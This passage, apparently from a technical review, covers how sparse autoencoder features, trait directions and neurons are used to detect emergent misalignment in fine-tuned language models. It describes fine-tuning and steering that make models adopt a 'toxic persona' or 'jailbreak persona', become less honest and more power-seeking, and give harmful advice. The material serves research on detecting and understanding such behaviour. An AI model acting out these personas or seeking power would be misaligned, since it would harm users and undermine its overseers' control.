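$$\mathbf z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf h+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf z+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation $\mathbf h$ into a longer list of numbers $\mathbf z$, one for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. In a common design called TopK, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Each feature also has a direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds these directions together in the amounts given by $\mathbf z$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

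$$\lVert\mathbf h-\hat{\mathbf h}\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}(\mathbf z),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many features. TopK SAEs can omit the penalty because they fix the number of active features in advance.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, malice lies along (1, 0) and sycophancy along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an SAE has learned these two directions as features and keeps only the one with the larger dot product. For the activation (3, 4), the dot products are 3 for malice and 5 for sycophancy. The SAE keeps sycophancy, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. The malice feature is therefore 0, although the malice trait score is 3.

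If fine-tuning moves the activation to (5, 4), the malice score rises by 2. But the malice feature stays at 0 because the dot product for sycophancy, now 6.2, is still larger. The SAE represents the shift as a rise of 1.2 in the sycophancy feature and a reconstruction error of length 1.6. The malice feature becomes active only when the first coordinate passes 8, and the sycophancy feature then drops to 0.

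A given shift in activations always changes a trait score by the same amount, but its effect on a feature depends on which other features are active. This competition between features can remove a false link between overlapping directions, as it does for (3, 4) if that activation comes from sycophancy alone. It can also hide a real change, as it does for (5, 4). An actual SAE is less crude than this example because it has many more features and keeps dozens of them active for each token.

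### From 2.1 million features to ten

The SAE that Wang and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active per token. They trained it on the base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining text, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after fine-tuning.

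They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message, then subtracted the average before fine-tuning from the average after it. They ranked the features by their mean increase across nine of their misaligned variants. A feature's number is its rank, so the toxic persona feature, #10, had the tenth-largest increase.

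A large increase in a feature's activation doesn't show that the feature affects behaviour, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, then kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment. These ten include the features ranked 340th, 401st and 573rd by increase in activation, but none of the nine that rose more than the toxic persona feature.

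The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and steering the original model with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. The other nine features also worked in both steering directions. Several respond to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice (#89) and one for sarcastic remarks in reported speech (#31).

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned variants, even when averaged over a single prompt. The researchers had picked this feature from 2.1 million partly because it increased in many of the same misaligned variants, which makes the result less surprising. Their experiments with mixed training data are a better test. The feature rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, though those variants still scored 0% for misalignment. Measurable misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice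 and 75% for code.

The feature doesn't track every kind of misalignment. Some variants that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written data became mildly misaligned, although the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Many of their answers were also garbled, and the researchers doubt that this mild misalignment is the same phenomenon. A low value for the feature therefore rules out only one route to bad behaviour.

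### The same search in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned variant with a variant fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, rather than with the original model. If a feature rises only because the training data are about medicine, it should rise in both variants, and the increase should cancel out.

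Even with this control, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of prompts and conversations. The relevant minority formed similar groups in all four models. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while features for refusal and the assistant's identity fell.

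The researchers read the feature descriptions, chose 126 candidates across the four models and steered with each. Twenty-five, or about 20%, induced misalignment, and how much a feature had risen did not correlate with how well it induced misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

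In the three models with this comparison, random features from the same top 200 produced an average misalignment rate of 0.2% or less, against 2.2–4.6% for the chosen features. So the descriptions helped to find features that affect behaviour, but the size of the increase didn't. A measurement that averages over the features that changed most would mainly reflect things like conversation format.

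Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of the features. They ran one million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 misalignment features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Because the models' training data are not public, this shows only what kind of text could have produced the features.

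Fine-tuning on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature rise in 21 of 23 cases, but the models tended to write web text instead of answering questions. Cleaning up the documents and adding matching user prompts helped little. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and a third of the answers in that case were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% for random documents treated the same way. A persona feature can therefore rise without the coherent misbehaviour that usually accompanies it, and the form of the training examples seems to matter as well as their content.

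### What a shared feature can explain

Suppose that the same feature rises in many variants, by different amounts. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, the activation shift is approximately the sum of the changes in the features, each multiplied by its direction $\mathbf d_i$. The change in the trait score along a direction $\mathbf t$ is then

$$\Delta s_{\mathbf t}\approx\sum_i\Delta z_i\,(\mathbf d_i\cdot\mathbf t).$$

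Suppose fine-tuning changes only one feature, whose direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the malice direction and 0.2 with the sycophancy direction. If the feature rises by 1, 2 and 5 in three variants, the malice score rises by 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 and the sycophancy score by 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so the two have a correlation of 1. The feature fully explains why the scores rise together, but they would be the same whether it represented malice, a villainous character or a theatrical style of writing.

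*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives an example of the last possibility. It compared persona vectors with the features of a crosscoder, a kind of SAE trained on two models at once. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten features closest to the evil vector and the ten closest to the hallucination vector. If fine-tuning made a model more theatrical, both scores would rise. The evil vector had no close match among the features. A feature for language about manipulation and exploitation had a cosine of about 0.3 with it, and so accounted for only about 9% of the vector's squared length.

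Steering with a feature and testing for several kinds of behaviour can show which traits it links. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the sarcasm feature (#31) could cause factual errors, whereas the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations instead. If both features rise in the same variants, illegal advice and factual errors will rise together, even if neither feature causes both.

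In practice, a component common to the fine-tuned variants may be a combination of several features that the training data happen to raise together. Variants trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate sarcasm features, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. No variant's mix of bad behaviours matched the mix that any single feature produced.

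### Split and merged features

A trait rarely corresponds to a single feature. To track sycophancy in three models, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) searched a database of feature descriptions for the word "sycophantic" and used the 50 closest matches in each model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) reports that features in a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. The number of sarcasm features found in GPT-4o may therefore depend partly on the decision to use an SAE with 2.1 million features. A researcher who tracks only one sarcasm feature could miss a rise in the others.

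Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has one feature for deception and another for flattery, and flattery always involves deception. A flattering answer should activate both features. But if the flattery feature's direction includes deception, the deception feature can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, and the sparsity penalty is smaller because fewer features are active. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature occurs only with a more general one, the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

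Absorption could create a false negative correlation between traits. Suppose that 40 out of 100 answers are deceptive in both the base model and a variant, but that 10 of those deceptive answers are also flattering in the base model and 30 in the variant. If the deception feature is inactive whenever a deceptive answer is also flattering, it is active in 30 answers before fine-tuning and 10 afterwards. The variant would appear more flattering and less deceptive, although it deceives as often as the base model.

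An SAE can also merge several specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, who call this absorption too, derive when it becomes worthwhile. Let $k$ related concepts be active at once, let $\alpha$ be the size of the part of each that the others don't share, and let $\lambda$ be the penalty per active feature. Separate features incur a penalty of $k\lambda$. A single shared feature incurs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

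$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

With three active concepts and $\alpha=0.5$, the boundary is 0.375. In synthetic data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 conditions. The boundary is lower when the concepts are more alike or when more of them are active together. Researchers are also most likely to suspect entanglement in these cases. If sycophancy, deception and manipulation share one feature, that feature will rise whenever any of them does, and the variants will seem to have a common cause even if only one of the traits changed.

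Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, try to prevent such problems by building general and specific features into the SAE as parents and children. Their SAE learned these pairs significantly better than existing SAEs. Most public SAEs that a study of traits would use lack this structure, so it makes sense to check a feature against related ones, for example by looking for deceptive answers on which the deception feature doesn't activate.

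### Features that depend on the training run

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can differ just because their weights started from different random values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs of a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov and colleagues got a more favourable result with 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each, trained on a layer of the much smaller GPT-2. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

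The unstable features differed individually from one SAE run to the next, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. This suggests that a trait score based on a group of features, or on the subspace they span, may be more reproducible than one based on a single feature.

A broad feature such as the toxic persona is probably more stable than one for a fragment of a word, but the direct way to check is to train a second SAE and look for the same feature there. Three of the four Llama features that induced misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments had also appeared in a 2025 study by Arditi and Chen. Because both studies used the same SAEs, this overlap doesn't show whether the features would appear in a different one. Even when a feature has a match in a second SAE, the two can differ considerably. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same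 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on a common test of whether a dictionary (the set of features an SAE has learned) is meaningful, which is to predict a concept from the five most informative features. On this test, fully trained SAEs beat the best versions with some parts frozen at random values by only 3.0–7.9%. With thousands of features to choose from, a few will predict almost any label fairly well. So if a feature predicts which answers are sycophantic, that is weak evidence that it represents sycophancy. Steering with the feature and comparing the effect to that of random features is a more convincing test.

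### Reading a variant with the base model's dictionary

Scores from different model variants are comparable only if they use the same features, so researchers usually train an SAE on the base model and freeze it. Nghiem and colleagues did this for the small SAE they compared with their trait directions. But fine-tuning can change activations in ways that the frozen SAE does not describe well.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared its activations before and after. After training on logical inference, the activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the lists of feature values had a cosine similarity of only 0.557. Some of this drop may come from how an SAE selects features. In the two-feature example, (7.9, 4) and (8.1, 4) are nearly identical activations, but the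 first activates only sycophancy and the second only malice, so their feature lists have a cosine similarity of 0.

Reconstruction error is a better guide to whether the dictionary still fits, and the evidence from it is mostly reassuring. *Llama Scope* (2024) found no significant deterioration when SAEs trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B were applied to the instruction-tuned version, except at the last layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found much the same for a diffusion language model. However, an SAE can reconstruct activations well on average and still distort the direction of interest. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, while an SAE further trained on chat data reached 0.98.

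One remedy is to continue training the SAE on each variant. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained models for five rounds on the models' own output and trained control models on real text. The original SAE fitted the self-trained models progressively worse than the controls. Training the SAE further largely restored the reconstruction, but in the smaller model, Pythia-160M, information that had been concentrated in a few features remained more spread out.

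They explain the mathematics with a simplified, linear SAE. Let the columns of $W$ be the directions of $k$ features at right angles to one another, and let $Q$ rotate them within the same subspace. The reconstruction depends only on $WW^\top$, and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top=WQQ^\top W^\top=WW^\top,$$

so it doesn't change. The feature values do change, from $\mathbf z$ to $Q^\top\mathbf z$. With a rotation of 45 degrees, a trait that had a value of 2 on one feature and 0 on another could have about 1.4 on both. A probe that reads all the features can compensate for this, but a researcher who follows the first feature would see a fall from 2 to 1.4 in a trait that had not changed.

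For correlations across variants, it is safer to keep the dictionary frozen and report its reconstruction error for each variant. If the error is much larger in the most misaligned variants, their feature scores are less reliable. Gupte and colleagues' training was far more disruptive than typical fine-tuning. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, was more than double the control's.

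Another option is to learn features from both models together, as a crosscoder does. An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, because small, rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards accurate prediction of the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\lVert(\mathbf h_{\text{ft}}-\mathbf h_{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\mathbf z\rVert^2.$$

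In a crosscoder, the two models share the feature values $\mathbf z$ but have separate decoders. Across ten fine-tuned models, some of them emergently misaligned, the method found features that controlled the new behaviour, and it performed about as well as methods that don't use SAEs. It is useful for discovering what changed in one variant, but training a separate crosscoder for each of 50 variants would produce 50 sets of features with no common scale.

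### Reading neurons instead

Many of these problems arise because an SAE is a second model that someone has to train. Neurons, the units in the feed-forward part of each layer, are already part of the language model. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so it resembles an SAE feature whose direction was learned during the language model's own training.

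Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits behind this estimate preliminary and notes that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

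Experiments support part of this. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

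Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

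That neuron is easy to interpret, but it represents a name, and a disposition such as sycophancy probably involves many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. This makes it less likely that a handful of neurons would be enough to measure a trait, though it is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

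Neurons have a clear advantage over sparse-autoencoder features for comparing model variants, because each neuron in a fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Using neurons also avoids relying on a learned dictionary, which may fit the fine-tuned model poorly or differ between training runs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the correspondence between neurons to find those behind emergent misalignment and other trained behaviours. Fine-tuning can still change what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, so its role may differ somewhat between the two models.

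Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen without labelled examples steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. A researcher could improve detection by using labelled examples to weight many neurons, but the result would be another trained probe, which would need the same checks for style and overlap as a probe on the residual stream.

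## Scoring a set of fine-tuned models

Trait directions, SAE features and neurons each give a short list of numbers for one model. To study how traits change together, a researcher needs the same measurements for many fine-tuned variants, taken the same way each time. The procedure below uses trait directions.

### From activations to a table

The researcher extracts the directions once, from the base model, and keeps them fixed. *Intrinsic Guardrails* gives some support for this. It found that the arrangement of personality directions was highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tuned versions, and that directions from the original model could still control misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* is less encouraging because it found that directions changed with the persona, but those personas came from prompts, not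 fine-tuning.

The next step is to run the same prompts through the base model and every variant. The 115 prompts that Nghiem and colleagues used consist of 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, plus 15 that put pressure on the model, such as "I need you to agree with me — just say yes." None of them mentions the traits. For each variant $v$, the researcher averages the activations over the prompts and subtracts the base model's average. The result is the activation shift $\Delta\mathbf h_v=\bar{\mathbf h}_v-\bar{\mathbf h}_0$. The change in the score for trait $t$ is its dot product with the trait direction, and dividing by the length of the base model's average activation puts different models on a similar scale:

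$$x_{v,t}=\frac{\Delta\mathbf h_v\cdot\mathbf d_t}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_0\rVert}.$$

Comparing models without this division would be meaningless, because the lengths differed by a factor of about 80 among Nghiem and colleagues' models. For variants of a single base model, the division doesn't affect correlations, because it divides every score by the same number.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the malice direction is (1, 0) and the sycophancy direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the base model's average activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. Four invented variants then give this table:

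| Variant | Activation shift | Malice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | (2, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | (0.5, 0) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| D | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The scores for individual prompts are also worth keeping. Their spread gives a standard error for each entry in the table, and they show whether a change comes from all the prompts or only from some, such as the emotional ones.

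### Correlation and principal components

The correlation between two columns of the table measures co-movement. For traits $a$ and $b$ it is

$$r_{ab}=\frac{\sum_v(x_{v,a}-\bar x_a)(x_{v,b}-\bar x_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_v(x_{v,a}-\bar x_a)^2\,\sum_v(x_{v,b}-\bar x_b)^2}},$$

which comes to 0.78 in the example. Seven traits give 21 such correlations, and principal-component analysis (PCA) is a way to summarise them. It looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across variants, with weights whose squares add up to one. This sum is the first principal component, and the weights are its loadings. In the example, the loadings are 0.63 for malice and 0.78 for sycophancy, and the component accounts for 89% of the total variance.

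The first component can explain a high percentage of the variance even when the traits are uncorrelated. For two traits with equal variances and a correlation of $r$, the first component's share is $(1+r)/2$, so even uncorrelated traits reach 50%. If two uncorrelated traits have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first component is the more variable trait, and its share is 9/(9 + 1) = 90%. A researcher can prevent this by dividing each column by its standard deviation before the analysis, or can report the correlations alongside the components.

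### One main component in 48 runs

Nghiem and colleagues applied this procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They scored seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility, power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets, which contained insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and school mathematics as a control. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times, with a different random seed and sample of 1,000 examples each time, for 48 runs in total. They used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

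A single component explained 78.6% of the variance in the 48 final sets of scores. Its loadings were 0.60 for harmlessness, 0.52 for helpfulness, 0.30 for honesty, 0.21 for corrigibility, and about −0.31 each for power-seeking and confidence. Because the squares must add up to one, the remaining loading, for sycophancy, is about −0.21. Fine-tuning generally moved the models towards the negative end of this component, so they became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking, at least according to these directions.

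If all seven traits had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation $r$ after aligning signs, the component's share would be $(1+6r)/7$, so a share of 78.6% would mean $r = 0.75$. The real table is less even, with harmlessness and helpfulness accounting for 63% of the squared loadings. This may be because these two scores changed the most, rather than because they are the most closely linked to the rest.

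The component doesn't depend much on any one dataset. When Nghiem and colleagues left out each of the four in turn, the cosine between the new component and the original was at least 0.989. The component also remained dominant when they corrected for the overlap between the seven directions.

Pooling the four models did not create the large first component either, since each model analysed separately had a first component with an even larger share of the variance, from 84.6% in Llama to 99.6% in Gemma. Pooling reduced the share because the models' own components point in somewhat different directions, with cosines to the pooled component from 0.81 (Qwen) to 0.96 (Gemma). However, the figures for single models come from only four datasets each. Four points vary in at most three dimensions around their average, so if seeds make little difference, the first component must explain at least a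 third of the variance, regardless of whether the traits change together.

### Detecting misaligned variants

Nghiem and colleagues developed the scores to detect emergent misalignment during training. They saved 13 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) from each run and measured how often each one gave misaligned answers to 72 open-ended questions. For each base model, they trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate this rate from the seven scores. The forest raises an alarm when its estimate exceeds 6%.

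The test used 468 checkpoints from 36 new fine-tuning runs on risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice and number sequences with negative associations. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning they actually exceeded 6%. The detector missed four of them and raised five false alarms. The next table compares it with detectors that use other information.

| Input to the detector | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
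|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main component only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven main components of the raw activation shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The "evil" direction is a persona vector built with Chen and colleagues' prompts. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues had shown that such vectors predict the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Here, the evil direction identified nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A random forest using the same direction flagged 8.4% of the safe checkpoints and missed 14.7% of the dangerous ones.

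Having seven numbers instead of one does not explain the difference. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, more than the 36.9% missed using concepts such as humour and formality.

Traits that change together can stand in for one another in a detector. The detector's success therefore doesn't show that the trait directions measure seven separate traits, and it shows little about whether a particular score measures the trait it is named after. When Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, the detector still missed only 2.8% with honesty as its sole input. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together reproduced every decision of the full set. Harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 63 of the 217, even though they include the two traits with the largest loadings. The rankings of the most useful traits were also mostly unrelated between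 models.

The test datasets also partly resembled the training data. Two of the three contain bad advice, as does one of the four datasets used to train the detector. When the researchers trained the detector without the medical advice dataset and tested it on that dataset, it missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. The detector also gave little early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the first dangerous result in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four.

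### Fine-tuning of any kind moves activations

The main difficulty in interpreting these scores is that harmless fine-tuning also changes activations, even on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, most of them unrelated to misalignment. They ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This average contained readable information about the training data. When they added it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model started writing about how to bake a cake.

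They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's values. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them.

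Similarly, after narrow fine-tuning, the persona vectors for dozens of roles all move in roughly the same direction, in both misaligned models and control models that stay aligned. The evidence covers only a handful of fine-tuned models per family, but it fits the observation in *Where is the Mind?* that fine-tuning can amount to adding one constant vector to the residual stream.

A shared shift like this can create correlations between traits. Suppose that each variant's shift consists of a common direction $\mathbf u$, multiplied by an amount $g_v$ that depends on how strongly fine-tuning affected the variant, plus a remainder $\mathbf r_v$ that is unrelated to $g_v$. Leaving out the normalisation, the covariance between two trait scores is

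$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta s_a,\Delta s_b)=\mathrm{Var}(g)\,(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf d_a)(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf d_b)+\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf d_a,\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf d_b).$$

If $g$ were the same in every variant, the first term would be zero and the common shift would not make the traits appear correlated. In practice, fine-tuning moves some variants further than others. Suppose $\mathbf u$ has a dot product of −0.5 with harmlessness, −0.3 with honesty and 0.3 with power-seeking. Variants that have moved further will then look less harmless, less honest and more power-seeking, even if the remainders are uncorrelated. The 78.6% component has the same pattern of signs.

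Two of Nghiem and colleagues' models, Llama and Gemma, look much like this. Nearly all the datasets moved the seven scores in almost the same direction (a cosine of about 0.98 with the main component). The mathematics data and the bad medical advice differed only in how far they moved the scores. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless datasets also moved the scores in a somewhat different direction.

Distance alone does not reliably show whether a model has become dangerous, particularly in longer training. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 5,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. None became dangerous, but an alarm that used only the main component flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

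### A matched benign control

The best way to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of training itself is to fine-tune a second model on data that differ only in being harmless. Nghiem and colleagues did this with an extreme-sports dataset whose answers are first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, then fine-tuned all four models on each version with three seeds each.

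In the table, drift is the length of the list of seven changes in score. The ratios for Mistral and Gemma are approximate.

| Model | Misaligned answers, reckless stories | Misaligned answers, safe stories | Drift with safe stories, as a share of drift with reckless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0.0% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.5% | 65% |
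| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.0% | 31% |

In Llama, nearly three quarters of the drift occurred without any misalignment. If a researcher had scored only the model trained on reckless stories, all of the drift would have looked like an effect of recklessness. The detector distinguished the two kinds of training better because it uses the pattern of the seven scores. The misalignment rate it predicted after the safe stories was 21% of the rate after the reckless ones for Llama, and 39% for Qwen. Across all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. All six misses were close to the 6% boundary, and four of them were in Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints.

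Two other Llama runs show the limits of the main component more clearly. Both had moved along it by about 0.49, or roughly half the length of the base model's average activation, but the one trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the one trained on subtly wrong advice gave 29.2%. Their seven individual scores differed, so the main component leaves out the information in the table that separates them.

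A control dataset needs to match in more than subject, for example in length. When Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o write safe counterparts to risky financial advice, the safe answers were significantly longer. With these data, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign a misaligned model, and attempts to misalign it again failed. With answers of similar length, they could misalign it again. Nghiem and colleagues describe matching the prompts in their sports data but not the length of the stories, so length may account for some of the difference between their two conditions.

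Researchers also need to check that fine-tuning on the control has no harmful effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples weakened models' refusals so much that attacks succeeded more than 52% of the time, even when the examples were selected to do less damage than a random choice. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiments, nine Mistral checkpoints from runs on the mathematics dataset, which was the control, exceeded the 6% threshold. The number sequences, which other researchers had designed to cause misalignment, did not do so in any of the four models.

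With a good control for each dataset, the simplest correction is to subtract its scores from those of the harmful variant and correlate the differences. Without one, a researcher can hold the length of the activation shift constant statistically. If two traits have a correlation of $r_{ab}$, and their correlations with the length $g$ are $r_{ag}$ and $r_{bg}$, the partial correlation is

$$r_{ab\cdot g}=\frac{r_{ab}-r_{ag}r_{bg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ag}^2)(1-r_{bg}^2)}}.$$

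If two traits correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.85 with the length of the shift, controlling for length reduces the correlation between them to 0.28. This can overcorrect, because harmful data also tend to produce longer shifts, so controlling for length may remove some of the effect under study. Subtracting a matched control avoids that problem but doubles the number of models to train.

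Mixing unrelated text into the training data can also make the common shift smaller. Minder and colleagues found that one unrelated text for every ten training examples already reduced it substantially, but models sometimes learned the intended content less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. They also found that broad fine-tuning, the kind used to produce chatbots, left little or no readable trace, so measurements on narrowly trained variants probably overestimate how much traits move together under ordinary fine-tuning.

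### What counts as one variant

Nghiem and colleagues' 48 runs contain much less information about co-movement than 48 unrelated variants would. The three seeds for a given model and dataset are close to being repeats. In the reckless sports runs, for example, the 95% interval for Llama's drift over three seeds was 0.563 to 0.574, whereas the safe runs were at 0.401 to 0.426. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is

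$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of seeds per dataset and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between datasets. If $\rho$ is 0.9, one model's 12 runs are worth about 4.3 independent ones.

This matters because correlations in small samples are unreliable. With 48 independent variants, a correlation of 0.28 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 12 it has to reach 0.58, and with four it has to reach 0.95. In *Drift-Bench* (2026), a study of how AI agents cope with faulty instructions from different kinds of user, the results for two kinds of user had a correlation of 0.73 across seven models, which was not significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.060).

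Comparing more traits also produces more false positives. Seven traits give 21 pairs, so about one would pass a 5% test by chance if none were related. The 53 traits for which Zeng and colleagues built directions would give 1,378 pairs and about 69 such false positives.

Checkpoints from the same run are even less independent than seeds. They lie along a single path from the base model to the final variant, and any two scores that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated along that path, even if they are unrelated. The stage of training can also change the correlations between scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code had completed an average of 93% of their task learning before misalignment appeared. Stopping early avoided misalignment in five of the seven combinations of model and seed that had developed it, while keeping at least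 90% of the task performance. A set that mixes variants from before and after misalignment appears would show a strong common component that a set of equally trained variants might not.

Nghiem and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their detection results by resampling whole runs, not individual checkpoints. This gives an interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints missed. The method is sensible, but it still treats the three seeds as independent, and the test included only three datasets. The uncertainty about how the detector would do on a new kind of data must be larger than this interval suggests.

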